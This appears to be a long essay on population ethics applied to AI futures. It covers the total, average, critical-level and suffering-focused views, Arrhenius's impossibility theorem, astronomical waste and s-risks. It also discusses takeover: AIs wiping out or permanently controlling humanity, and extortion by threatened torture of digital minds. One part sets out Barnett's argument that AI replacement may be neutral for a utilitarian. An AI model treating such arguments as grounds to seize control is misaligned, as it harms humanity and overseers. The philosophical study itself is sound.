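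Greaves describes a dilemma about how high to set the critical level. Whatever the level, a large enough population of lives barely above it is better than any given population of excellent lives. If *c* is 15, a thousand trillion digital minds at 15.1 would make the replacement future better than the no-AI one. If the level is low, those lives are barely good, and the result is nearly as hard to accept as the repugnant conclusion. Raising the level makes those lives better, but good lives below it then count as greater losses, which makes the sadistic conclusion worse. If *c* is 15, adding 50 trillion minds with a welfare of −50 subtracts 3,250 trillion, while adding a thousand trillion minds with a welfare of 10 subtracts 5,000 trillion, so it would be better to add the miserable minds.

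Arrhenius shows that the view also implies a strong sadistic conclusion. For any population in which everyone's life is worse than nothing, there is a worse one in which everyone's life is worth living. If *c* is 15, for example, 14,000 trillion minds at 10 are worse than a thousand trillion minds at −50.

He has another example that doesn't involve suffering. Suppose engineers could double the number of digital minds in the replacement future and raise each one's welfare from 10 to 11. There would be more minds, all equally well off and better off than before. But with *c* at 15, the loss from digital minds would grow from 5,000 trillion to 8,000 trillion, so the change would make the future worse.

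Very short digital lives are an extreme case of the problem. The economist Robin Hanson forecasts an economy run mainly by emulated minds, with most of the work done by "spurs", copies that exist for minutes or hours to do a single task. If each spur had one good hour, 8,766 of them would together experience one good year, but with *c* at 15 their existence would count as a loss of about 131,000 good life-years. Mogensen concludes that Hanson's future looks like a moral catastrophe on this view, although the total view could rate it highly.

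We could set the critical level for spurs at zero. Blackorby and colleagues propose something similar for animals that live only in the present, because they think the critical level should reflect the value of a life whose parts are connected over time. Mogensen objects that this brings back the repugnant conclusion. If the critical level for ants is zero, a large enough number of ants with barely good lives is better than any human population, and the same would be true of spurs.

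How we count minds also becomes much more important. If we counted every ten digital minds in the replacement future as one mind with a welfare of 100, the average would be above the no-AI future's, and the critical-level value would rise from −5,000 trillion to 8,500 trillion. The replacement future would then be better than the no-AI future on all three views, even though no one's experiences had changed.

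### Two compromises

Variable-value views are a compromise between the total and average views. They multiply average welfare by a function of population size that rises almost in proportion to the number of people at first and then levels off. Extra people therefore matter a lot in a small population but hardly at all in a huge one.

For instance, we could value a future at *A* × *N*/(1 + *N*/*K*), where *K* determines how soon the curve flattens. The no-AI future is better than the shared future if *K* is 1 trillion, but worse if *K* is a thousand trillion. The ranking switches when *K* is about 6 trillion, and it is hard to see how we could determine whether the right value is higher or lower.

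The compromise avoids the repugnant conclusion but still implies the sadistic conclusion. Arrhenius illustrates this with the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's version, in which each extra person counts for 90 percent as much as the one before. If the population is one person with welfare of 100, adding two people at 1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94, so on this version adding the person with the bad life is better.

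The philosopher Theodore Sider devised a view that avoids the repugnant conclusion without conflicting with mere addition. It gives most weight to the best-off person with a good life, less to the next, and so on. Greaves points out that this view implies inequality is good. If Jim has 100 units of welfare and Bob has 20, it implies that moving 40 from Jim to Bob makes the outcome worse. Sider offered the view only as a counterexample and never defended it.

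Critical-range views replace the single critical level with a range of welfare levels. On these views, according to *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, adding a life above the range improves a population, while adding one within the range makes the new population incommensurable with the old. Thornley explains that critical-level views fail to capture two intuitions many people find appealing, the first of which concerns such a range.

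We can apply Sen's approach to uncertain weights to critical levels from 5 to 15. The no-AI future is then better than the empty one, the shared future is better than the replacement one, and the mixed future is worse than all the others. But the shared and no-AI futures can't be ranked, because the shared future is better at a critical level of 5 and worse at 15. Many people might find this a fair description of their own uncertainty. The approach also means that a thousand trillion good lives in the shared future can cancel out 1,360 extra years for everyone alive today, much as Broome's greedy neutrality did.

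### An impossibility theorem

All these views have at least one implication that most people find hard to believe. Arrhenius argues that no amount of ingenuity will produce a view without one. His 2011 theorem uses five conditions, which in plain words are:

1. If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than everyone in the other, it is the better population.
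2. Giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely good ones can make up for one person being slightly worse off.
3. Making one well-off person slightly worse off can be acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to the same level as her.
4. There is some number of miserable lives so bad that adding them is never better than adding lives worth living, however many of those there are.
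5. Whatever population we start with, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible ones such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones along with any number of barely good lives.

Arrhenius proves that no population axiology (a theory that ranks populations of different sizes) can satisfy all five conditions. The total view violates the last condition because it lets enough barely good lives outweigh any amount of misery. The average view and any view with a positive critical level violate the fourth.

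The proof repeatedly trades small changes in welfare against large changes in population size until the conditions contradict each other. Thomas later published much shorter proofs of Arrhenius's theorems and corrected what appeared to be a problem in the sixth, Arrhenius's favourite.

Someone who holds a lexical view can reject the proof's assumption that a finite series of slight steps leads from a wonderful life down to a barely good one, but a version of the argument about risky choices doesn't need this assumption. Another reply might be that some populations are incomparable. In his 2000 paper, Arrhenius responds that it isn't clear why someone who cares only about welfare, and thinks we can compare different people's welfare, would find very good lives incomparable with barely good ones. He finds incomparability much more plausible for people who also value things such as liberty.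 Incomparability would be little help against the 2011 theorem, which doesn't assume that we can rank every pair of populations. The theorem's conditions require definite rankings in certain cases, so a theory that provides no ranking in those cases violates them.

Anyone who wants one theory to settle whether AI improves the future will therefore have to accept something that seems false. Greaves describes choosing between theories as choosing which intuition one is "least unwilling to give up". Someone who gives up the fifth condition may favour the replacement future, while someone who gives up the fourth may favour the no-AI future. Neither can refute the other just by pointing to an absurd implication. People who can't decide might divide their confidence among several theories.

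The theorem still allows agreement about particular cases. The three views in the table and a view that counts only existing people all rank the shared future above the replacement one. So a company choosing between them wouldn't have to settle population ethics first.

### Everyone who has already lived

The averages in the table leave out the dead, wild animals and any life on other planets. This doesn't change how the total view ranks the futures, because those lives add the same amount to each, but it does affect the averages. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that if the background population (the lives that exist whatever we choose) is large enough, the average view ranks outcomes like a critical-level view with the critical level set at the background population's average welfare.

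The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose there are *Z* background lives with an average welfare of *z*. If we add a future with *N* individuals and a total welfare of *S*, the new average is

*z* + (*S* − *Nz*)/(*Z* + *N*)

When *Z* is huge, the denominator is almost the same for every future. The ranking then depends on *S* − *Nz*, which is the critical-level formula with *z* as the critical level.

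If the background average is 5, *S* − *Nz* is about 5,206 trillion for the shared future, 5,000 trillion for the replacement future, 65 trillion for the no-AI future, 0 for the empty future and −1,000 trillion for the mixed future. With a large enough background, the shared and replacement futures should therefore overtake the no-AI future on the average view. The next table shows how large the background has to be.

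| Background lives, averaging 5 each | No-AI average | Shared average | Replacement average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| 100 billion | 63.9 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| 10 trillion | 10.9 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| 100 trillion | 5.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |

The order changes at about 12 trillion background lives. Each digital mind is worse off than a later human in the no-AI future but better off than the background average. There are enough digital minds to raise that average more than a trillion humans would. Tarsney and Thomas show that variable-value views behave the same way when the background is large enough.

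About 100 billion humans have ever lived, far too few to change the order here, but counting animals could easily change it. In the 2022 version of *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 660,000 trillion mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs. They also consider counting each animal for less than a human because its brain is smaller and its life shorter. If every mammal is treated as a mouse, which has 1/2,875 as many cortical neurons as a human, the total after both discounts is still equivalent to 23 trillion humans.

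The average welfare of these animals is much harder to estimate. Most wild animals die young, so Tarsney and Thomas think their average lifetime welfare may be close to zero. If so, the average view would rank the futures much as the total view does. Anyone who adopted it to avoid preferring the replacement future would then prefer that future anyway. If most background lives instead belong to advanced alien civilisations, the average could be very high or very low.

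The background average could also be negative. The average view would then favour adding miserable lives, as long as they were less miserable than that average. Parfit imagined people in a hell whose tyrants truthfully promise that any children these people have will suffer slightly less than they do. On the average view, they ought to have the children. Mogensen says most population ethicists find this extremely implausible, but non-philosophers tended to judge it good to add the unhappy people when he and his colleagues gave them concrete examples of this kind.

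Supporters of the average view could count only individuals who might exist in the future. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the appealing idea of making the world as a whole better. They also show that two agents acting at different times can both follow this rule, know everything relevant, and still bring about an outcome that each thinks worse than another they could have produced together. Finally, they argue that even the future contains a large background population, because most choices will hardly change how many wild animals live at each level of welfare over the next century. This last point is weaker for advanced AI, which could affect wild animals more than most choices do.

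Background populations also make survival more important on the average view. Tarsney and Thomas compare raising the welfare of 10 billion present people from 1 to 1.5 with reducing a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe that would prevent 10¹⁷ later people from living at welfare 2. With no background population, the two options are equally good if the second reduces that chance by 25 percentage points. With 10 trillion background lives at an average welfare of zero, a reduction of about 0.0125 points is enough, and with 10²⁰ such lives, about 0.0000025 points is enough.

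Tarsney and Thomas illustrate a strange consequence of this dependence on distant lives. They imagine that everyone in our galaxy accepts the average view and everyone in Andromeda accepts the total view. The Andromedans could breed quintillions of small animals with almost no welfare and send us proof. We would then have reason to act much more like people who accept the total view, even though nothing in our galaxy had changed.

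### Astronomical waste

The future could contain far more minds than the running example does. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost for each second that humanity delays settling other star systems. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars, that a computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ operations per second. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ minds at once, and each century of delay would lose about 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. If minds can't run on computers and each star supports 10 billion biological humans instead, the loss is still more than 10 trillion potential lives per second.

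Bostrom concludes that on the total view safety matters far more than speed, even though this argument seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Delay wastes only the starlight emitted in the meantime, while extinction would waste all that remains. If the stars will last another billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 percent of what civilisation could achieve. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves the same amount in expectation. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom says that a reduction of one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

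The running example gives a similar result without space travel. If the shared future arrives only after everyone now alive has died, its total falls only from 10,211 trillion to 10,200 trillion. Suppose the only alternative to the shared future is the empty one, and an immediate attempt has a 50 percent chance of success. On the total view, waiting that long would be worthwhile if it raised the chance to 50.06 percent, as long as the delay didn't become permanent. Existing people would lose a great deal, and Bostrom acknowledges in the same paper that a person-affecting view has to balance safety against the speed needed to save them.

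Bostrom's figures assume that people or their machines can reach other galaxies and use most of the energy there. They also assume that no other civilisation would have used it otherwise, which is why he counts only our supercluster. If humanity stayed on Earth and could expect to last only four more centuries, as Thorstad's 20 percent risk per century implies, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about four years. Safety might still matter more than speed, but that would no longer be obvious.

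Bostrom's conclusion still holds if we depart from the total view by discounting the future somewhat or widening our idea of what makes a life good, provided that a large part of value keeps growing in proportion to the number of lives and those lives are good enough. With a critical level of 15, for example, filling the supercluster with minds at a welfare level of 10 would be a disaster, and every second of delay would be a gain. Whether a civilisation run by AIs would count as waste is a separate question, but on the total view the replacement future loses only about 2 percent of the shared future's value, while the empty future loses almost all of it.

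## Futures that hold both more happiness and more suffering

On the total view, the mixed future is far better than the no-AI future, with about 4,000 trillion good life-years against 70 trillion. But the mixed future also contains a hundred trillion digital minds with lives at −50, a thousand for every human who has ever lived. Many people would rather have no AI than create those lives. The early deaths of existing people can't explain this preference on the total view, because they remove only 0.28 trillion good life-years. Someone with this preference probably thinks that suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness, or that some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can make up for it.

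### How much extra weight suffering needs

On the total view, one mind at −50 cancels out five minds at 10. The mixed future has nine happy minds for every miserable one, so it comes out well ahead. Now suppose we multiply all negative welfare by a weight *w* before adding it up. Each miserable mind then cancels out 5*w* happy ones, which is all nine if *w* is 1.8. The no-AI future overtakes the mixed future just before that. In trillions of good life-years, the two are equal when

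9,000 − 5,000*w* = 70

so *w* is about 1.79. Anyone who thinks suffering matters twice as much as happiness will therefore prefer the no-AI future. But she will switch back to the mixed future if fewer than about one in eleven of the digital minds are miserable, instead of one in ten.

Giving suffering extra weight can be hard to distinguish from correcting a measurement of how bad it is. If the miserable lives were actually at −90, the total view would favour the no-AI future without any extra weight. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, thinks there is no natural unit of welfare, so he treats one unit of suffering as equal to one of happiness. He also observes that when people imagine trading days of intense pleasure for days of intense pain, the pain tends to seem larger. This could mean that suffering deserves extra weight, or that the worst pains are further from zero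 than the best pleasures.

### Views that give happiness little or no credit

Negative utilitarians give priority to reducing suffering. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) describes a classical version of the view, on which the best outcome is the one with the least suffering and happiness doesn't count at all. The figures in the running example subtract the bad in each life from the good, so they can't show exactly how this version ranks the futures. But if we leave out animals, the empty future would probably come first, because people in it suffer for only a few more years and nobody follows them. The view also implies that we should end all sentient life immediately if we could, which many philosophers treat as a decisive objection.

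Benatar's argument that coming into existence is always a harm gives another reason to think that happiness can't justify creating anyone. The argument depends on his claim, defended in *Every Conceivable Harm*, that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody.

Benatar thinks this explains several common beliefs, including the procreation asymmetry. Another is that we are sad about people who suffer on distant islands but don't mourn the happy people missing from uninhabited ones. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz explains the procreation asymmetry more simply, by saying we may start a life if and only if it would be worth continuing. Benatar replies that this only restates the asymmetry, and that Metz can't explain the belief about islands.

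Benatar's view counts against the no-AI future as well as the mixed one, because nearly all of the trillion later humans in the no-AI future would suffer at some point. But he wouldn't welcome the empty future. According to Crooked Timber's *Better Never to Have Been* (2008), he thinks we have a powerful reason to bring about human extinction, but only by permissible means such as having no children, and not by murder. He would presumably prefer that existing people live out their 40 good life-years and are the last generation.

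Digital minds that never suffered would be an exception, since Benatar says a life with no bad in it is neither a harm nor a benefit. The philosopher Campbell Brown objects that if two lives are free of pain but one has more pleasure, Benatar's view implies that both are exactly as good as never existing, and also that the one with more pleasure is better.

### Mogensen's argument

A less extreme view allows happiness to outweigh most suffering but not the very worst. Mogensen calls it lexical threshold negative utilitarianism. It holds that some lives are so terrible that adding even one of them makes an outcome worse, however many good lives come with it. He doesn't endorse the view, but he derives it from five premises that many people find plausible:

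1. Completeness: of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Separability: adding the same people to two populations doesn't change which is better.
4. Some number of tortured lives would be worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
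5. Adding good lives makes an outcome worse if enough bad lives come with them, even if those lives are only mildly bad.

Suppose the number in the fourth premise is ten billion. If one tortured life were at least as good as a million mildly bad ones, then two would be at least as good as two million, and ten billion would be at least as good as ten billion million. That contradicts the premise, so one tortured life is worse than any number of mildly bad lives.

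Suppose a thousand trillion blissful minds are added to the empty future. By the fifth premise, there is some number of mildly bad lives that, if added along with them, would make the future worse than the empty one. One tortured life is worse than all those mildly bad lives together, so adding the blissful minds and one tortured life would also make the future worse than the empty one.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up at least one premise, and each choice has a cost.

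| Premise | Who rejects it | What they have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | People who think some populations are incomparable | Some larger number of tortured lives still can't be outweighed |
| Transitivity | A few philosophers, including Temkin | A can be at least as good as B, and B as good as C, when A isn't as good as C |
| Separability | Supporters of average and variable-value views | Lives in ancient Egypt can affect whether it is good to have children now |
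| Tortured lives are worse than any number of mildly bad ones | Supporters of total, weighted and critical-level views | Enough mildly bad lives are worse than ten billion tortured ones |
| Enough bad lives outweigh any good ones | Lexical total utilitarians | Some lives are so good that they justify any number of mildly bad ones |

Giving up completeness doesn't help the mixed future much. If ten billion tortured lives are too many for any happiness to outweigh, and a life at −50 counts as tortured, the mixed future has ten thousand times that many. Mogensen concludes that people who want to avoid these implications have to reject one of the last two premises. But the argument doesn't set a threshold for how bad a tortured life has to be. Someone could set it so low that perhaps no life would ever fall below it, and the view would then give little guidance on real choices.

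### Omelas and the threshold

Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* seems to support the conclusion. The happiness of a whole city depends on keeping one child in misery, and some citizens leave when they find out. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with them because using the child this way is wrong, which doesn't show that the city's happiness is worth less than the child's misery. He then imagines a child in a far-off country whose suffering isn't the source of the city's happiness, but whose rescue would destroy that happiness. In this case, he no longer feels that the child must be rescued.

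The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* objects that destroying a city may be bad for other reasons, and that the example may appeal to status quo bias. It proposes starting with a world where nobody exists and asking whether to create both the happy people and the miserable ones. This is closer to the running example's choice about digital minds, none of whom exist yet. The reply also notes that suffering can be far worse than the child's, so a defender of the threshold could agree with Mogensen about Omelas.

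Other critics doubt that there could be a threshold. Baker (2024), in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, imagines a series of lives that contain only pain. The first is long and agonising, and the last is a single second of barely noticeable pain. Each life after the first is either half a second shorter than the one before or very slightly less painful. Baker shows that if enough lives like the first are worse than any number like the last, then for some pair of neighbouring lives, ten billion of the milder one would not be worse than one of the harsher. He finds this incredible because the two are so similar.

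The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that a threshold can be abrupt even when the change across it is tiny. A very slightly bad experience differs little from a neutral one, yet no number of neutral experiences is as bad. Baker thinks this comparison fails because neutral experiences aren't bad, while the threshold would have to separate two bad things. Simon Knutsson, quoted in the online post *Against negative utilitarianism*, suggests instead that additional happiness may matter less and less as there is more of it. If the total value of happiness has a limit, enough suffering can outweigh any amount of happiness without a sharp break between kinds of pain. But the value of a happy life would then depend on how much happiness there already was, which conflicts with separability.

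Thornley argues in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* that views without such thresholds also face a dilemma. Baker's series therefore gives reason to doubt the threshold, but does not by itself show that the total view is correct.

### Suffering without AI

The no-AI future would also contain misery. In the table, each of its trillion later humans has 70 good life-years, but a real population with that average would include many people with terrible lives. Baker cites a survey of 480 people in India and the United States in which 7.7 percent said they would prefer never to have been born. The same share of a trillion people would be 77 billion, though this is only a rough guide because the sample was small and people can misjudge their own lives.

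Farmed animals are far more numerous. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012. At that rate, people would slaughter about 620 trillion animals over the roughly 9,100 years of the no-AI future, six times the number of miserable digital minds in the mixed future. If each animal's life had a welfare of −0.05, enough to cancel out two and a half good weeks of human life, the no-AI total would fall from 70 trillion to 39 trillion. If suffering also counted for more than about 2.3 times as much as happiness, the total would be negative and the empty future would be better. So giving suffering enough weight to reject the mixed future may make the no-AI future only slightly better than extinction, or worse.

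The figure of −0.05 may be too low. Most farmed land animals are chickens raised for meat, which farmers usually slaughter at four to eight weeks old. Mogensen reports that Norwood and Lusk, who studied farm animals' welfare, think these chickens in the United States have lives worth living, but judge the lives of caged hens and most pigs to be worse than nothing. Mogensen expects any error about the chickens to be small. Farming could also change without advanced AI, since cheap meat grown from cells would remove much of the reason to keep animals.

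Wild animals far outnumber farmed ones. Mogensen cites estimates of 10,000 trillion living ants, ten times the number of digital minds in the replacement future. A trout may produce 20,000 young and a cod a million or more, and nearly all of them die before adulthood. If their short lives contain little except a painful death, most wild animals may have lives that are worse than nothing, though perhaps only slightly. The fifth premise of Mogensen's argument implies that enough of these lives outweigh even the best human ones. A lexical total utilitarian can deny this and still think the world is good on the whole.

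But stopping AI wouldn't end this suffering, and neither would human extinction, which many wild animals could survive. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that someone who accepts the threshold might want humanity to survive because people could reduce wild animals' suffering, or even abolish all suffering. Advanced AI might help them. The replacement future might also contain less suffering than the no-AI future, since it has no farms and none of its digital minds has a life below zero.

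### Cruelty, carelessness and by-products

Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the danger of severe suffering on a scale vastly greater than all the suffering on Earth so far. They argue that superintelligence could cause or prevent such suffering. If it had good values and no rivals, it could stop people from torturing digital minds for amusement. It could also prevent economic competition from filling the world with anxious, overworked minds, if those turned out to be the most productive.

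A superintelligence whose goals gave no weight to suffering might create vast numbers of worker programs that feel pain, if pain was an efficient way to control them. It might also run detailed simulations of people, or of evolution, which would repeat the suffering of wild animals many times over. Even an AI with nearly the right goals could cause disaster if, for example, it learned to value punishment more than relief from pain.

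Optimists reply that hardly anyone wants bad outcomes for their own sake. Sotala and Gloor quote West's argument that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". People farm animals intensively because it produces meat cheaply, and would stop if a kinder method became cheaper. Carl Shulman argues that advanced civilisations might devote some of their resources to producing as much pleasure as possible, and others to producing as much suffering as possible. If pleasure and suffering take equal resources to produce, even a slight preference for pleasure could lead to more happiness than suffering.

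Factory farming also shows the weakness of the reply, because tens of billions of animals can suffer each year without anyone wanting them to. Laziness is harmless only when the cheapest method doesn't cause suffering. Some agents might also create suffering deliberately without valuing it. For instance, an AI could threaten to torture digital minds to extort something from a rival that cares about them.

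Anthis adds that a being can suffer without having the power to protect itself. The future may contain huge numbers of small, strange minds with nothing to trade and no political influence, and an AI that shared human values might care about them no more than humans do. His reasons for hope include past moral progress, the benefits of cooperation and the chance that more beings who can suffer will be able to defend their interests. When he combined his rough scores for all these arguments in different ways, the expected value of human expansion into space came out highly negative about 30 percent of the time, weakly negative 40 percent and weakly positive 30 percent. These percentages show how much his answer depends on how he combined the scores, not how likely the future is to be good or bad. They also compare expansion with its absence, so they don't directly show whether AI would be better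 than no AI.

How much the optimists' reply matters depends on how we weigh suffering. If good intentions reduced the share of miserable minds in the mixed future from one in ten to one in a thousand, that future would be better than the no-AI future even with suffering weighted nearly 200 times as heavily as happiness. But a trillion minds would still have lives at −50. For someone who thinks no happiness can outweigh even one such life, creating them all would make the future worse.

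## Whether it matters if AIs replace humans

No digital mind in the replacement future has welfare below zero, so the objection to the mixed future doesn't apply here. On the total view, the replacement future is about 140 times as good as the no-AI future. Many people would still call it a catastrophe, some because 8 billion people die early. Others would object even if the last humans had all died peacefully in old age, because they don't want AIs to replace humanity.

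### Barnett's argument

In 2024 and 2025, Matthew Barnett challenged a common argument for delaying AI. Its first premise is Bostrom's point about astronomical waste, that losing the future is far worse than reaching it late. Its second is that AI might wipe out humanity or permanently take control, and that a delay would make this less likely. The conclusion is that the benefit of a delay far outweighs the harm to people alive now.

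Barnett doubts that utilitarianism supports this conclusion. An impartial utilitarian counts the welfare of any being, human or machine. If an asteroid destroyed all complex life, nobody would be left to have any welfare. But AIs that wiped out humans would probably carry on a civilisation of their own, which could spread through space and contain a great deal of welfare. Barnett concludes that people who treat the two disasters alike are usually relying on a preference for the human species.

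Parfit thought the difference between peace and a war that killed 99 percent of people was much smaller than the difference between that war and one that killed everyone. His reason was that human extinction would prevent everything of value that might have come later. That reason is weaker if AIs outlive us. Suppose a safety measure makes the shared future one percentage point more likely. Measured by total welfare, this is worth about 102 trillion good life-years if the alternative is the empty future, but only about 2 trillion if it is the replacement future.

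Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could still argue for delay, for instance by showing that AIs wouldn't be conscious or would create immense suffering. He says people rarely offer much evidence for such claims. He also thinks the death of everyone now alive would be terrible, whatever came afterwards.

However, concern for existing people makes Barnett more doubtful about delay. In one calculation, he supposes that AI has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve that chance. About 680 million people, or 8.3 percent of the population, would die during the pause, and he assumes that medicine developed by AI could have saved them. The pause would then put the average person in more danger than the extra 1 percent risk would. But it is very optimistic to assume that AI would prevent nearly every death as soon as it arrived. Barnett agrees that delay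 makes sense for someone who thinks extinction is likely.

### Minds that may feel nothing

If AIs have no welfare, the replacement future is no better than the empty one. Barnett thinks sophisticated AIs will probably be conscious, even if they have strange goals. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips might enjoy making them, much as people enjoy owning expensive watches. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a flatworm over 530 million years ago. Most theories also explain consciousness by how a system processes information, and a machine could imitate that processing.

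One critic replied that evolution worked under constraints that engineers don't face. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain at the same time, and it may use pleasure and pain to do this. AIs are usually trained by a separate process that adjusts the network after each attempt, and the network never receives the reward as an input. If feelings evolved to solve a problem that AIs don't have, the octopus is poor evidence about AIs. The critic gave this kind of explanation only about a 20 percent chance of being right.

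Some philosophers think a being could have welfare without consciousness, by achieving its goals or gaining knowledge. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* grants that this is possible but doubts that such lives would be worth much. It argues that few of us would want extra years as a kind of sleepwalker, even if we wrote great novels or mastered chess in that time. It also imagines a world of unconscious systems like AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, all getting better in their fields with no one aware of it. This is persuasive about a world with no experiences at all, but it doesn't show that unconscious achievements would be worthless to someone who also had a conscious life.

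The next table shows how much the comparison depends on whether digital minds have consciousness, or whatever else welfare requires. It assumes that either all the digital minds have the welfare in the original example or none of them has any. The totals are in trillions of expected good life-years, and the no-AI future stays at 70 trillion throughout.

| Chance that digital minds have welfare | Shared future | Replacement future | Share of the shared future's value lost by replacement |
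|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 211 | 0.04 | almost all |
| 0.1% | 221 | 10 | 95% |
| 1% | 311 | 100 | 68% |
| 10% | 1,211 | 1,000 | 17% |
| 50% | 5,211 | 5,000 | 4% |
| 100% | 10,211 | 10,000 | 2% |

The replacement future has a higher expected total than the no-AI future once the chance that the AIs have welfare exceeds about 0.7 percent. At 1 percent, someone who maximises expected total welfare would prefer the replacement future, even though it would almost certainly contain no welfare after the last human died. Barnett's contrast with the asteroid holds only at a much higher probability, because at 1 percent, replacing the shared future with the AI-only one would lose two-thirds of the expected value.

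The table also gives digital minds the same chance of having welfare in both futures. But humans who stayed in control might take care to build minds that could feel. If the chance were 50 percent in the shared future and 10 percent in the replacement future, replacement would lose about 81 percent of the value. Barnett accepts that work on aligning AI with human preferences would matter to a utilitarian if it made conscious minds more likely. He doubts it would, because he expects people to build whichever minds produce goods most cheaply, and that design would probably be the same whoever was in charge.

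### What the AIs would want

Even if AIs are conscious, they might do little to create good lives. Some people think of future AIs as humanity's children, but the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and doing its own strange version of maximising profit.

Barnett expects AIs to be more like us, because they learn from human writing and pick up human ideas about what matters. He adds that humans aren't especially good at maximising welfare. Most people aren't utilitarians, and they breed large numbers of animals, mainly for food. They also like to preserve wild places, where many animals suffer. AIs could care more about welfare in general than we do.

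One of his critics objects that this compares the wrong things, because minds designed to have wonderful lives could have far more welfare than the same resources would produce as a by-product of ordinary work. Suppose the thousand trillion digital minds in the replacement future are all workers, and their 10,000 trillion good life-years are a by-product of that work. If someone devoted 1 percent of the resources supporting them to minds that had a thousand times as much welfare for the same resources, that 1 percent would produce the equivalent of 100,000 trillion good life-years. The total would then depend mostly on whether anyone with power deliberately tried to create good lives, which we know some humans want to do.

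Another critic makes a similar point with a simple model. There are a million possible sets of values, and living humans hold a thousand of them, including his own. If humans stay in control and give each set equal weight, his gets a thousandth of the total. If AIs hold a random selection from the million, his gets an expected weight of only a millionth. The size of the selection doesn't change this, because a larger selection is more likely to include his set but gives each set less weight.

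Barnett doubts that concern for welfare is like a random draw from a million possible values, because wanting there to be good experiences is a fairly simple goal that many kinds of conscious mind might arrive at. The critic replied that people arrive at it partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and that AIs may lack these capacities.

Both sides largely admit that they lack strong evidence. Barnett concludes from this that the value of alignment is unclear for a utilitarian, and perhaps roughly neutral. But uncertainty makes the two futures equal in expected value only if the probabilities balance. If human control had a 60 percent chance of producing 10,000 trillion good life-years and AI control had a 50 percent chance, human control would produce 1,000 trillion more in expectation, about 14 times the total in the no-AI future.

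They were also imagining different AIs. Barnett meant systems like employees, who don't share all their employer's goals but are usually cooperative and fit into the surrounding culture. Such AIs might well build a good civilisation, but they seem unlikely to kill everyone. In the replacement future, existing people die early. If the AIs killed them, that would be evidence that the AIs cared little about others' welfare, which is a reason to expect their civilisation to be worse.

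### Values and species

Speciesism is giving someone's interests less weight merely because of her species. Barnett's critics deny that they are speciesist. They want the future to contain things they value, and they expect AIs to care about those things less than humans would. Someone who would welcome an AI with good values and dread a human tyranny with bad ones is using species as evidence of values, rather than ranking futures by species.

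Barnett tested this by asking about other large changes, such as genetically engineered people, human minds copied onto computers, and conscious aliens arriving through a portal. The critic with the model of a million values was fairly relaxed about the first two, because he expected those minds to share most of his values. He worried more about the aliens, but less than about AIs in general, partly because the aliens wouldn't be superintelligent. These answers fit a concern about values and power better than a preference for human biology.

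Other critics do prefer humans. One said he was happy to value a continuing human civilisation above an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. Barnett's charge is accurate for someone who would hold this preference whatever the AIs were like, but that alone doesn't show that the preference is a mistake.

### Keeping the choice open

Several readers gave a more cautious reason for keeping humans in control. If we later discover that AIs would make better use of the universe, we can still hand it over to them, but we can't reverse human extinction.

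Barnett replied that this keeps options open only for someone who trusts humans to choose well. Delay isn't neutral either, since the current generation would die and leave the decision to people with different values.

On the total view, keeping the choice open may be worth little. Suppose digital minds have a 50 percent chance of having welfare, and we can either accept the replacement future now or wait until we know. Accepting it now has an expected total of 5,000 trillion. If we wait, we get 10,000 trillion if the minds have welfare and we step aside, and 70 trillion if they don't and we keep the no-AI future. The average is 5,035 trillion, less than 1 percent more than accepting now. Waiting becomes the worse option if there is more than about a 0.7 percent chance that humans would refuse to step aside after learning that the minds have welfare.

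The case for human control is stronger if that control leads to the shared future. As long as the digital minds would be the same in both futures, the shared future has about 211 trillion more good life-years than the replacement future, whether or not those minds feel anything. A utilitarian who could choose the shared future could therefore prefer it without settling what AIs are like.

### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

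The shared future depends on there being room for everyone. Conflict is harder to avoid if every resource spent on a human could produce more welfare elsewhere. Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that turns resources into welfare so efficiently that maximising total welfare would require sacrificing all of humanity to it. He thought this counted against utilitarianism.

Nozick's utility monster was only a thought experiment, but Shulman and Bostrom think engineers might build digital minds that resemble it. Such minds, which they call super-beneficiaries, could be cheap to run and much faster or happier than humans. In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) asks how we should divide resources between such minds and humans. He supposes that the resources needed to support one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the human's welfare.

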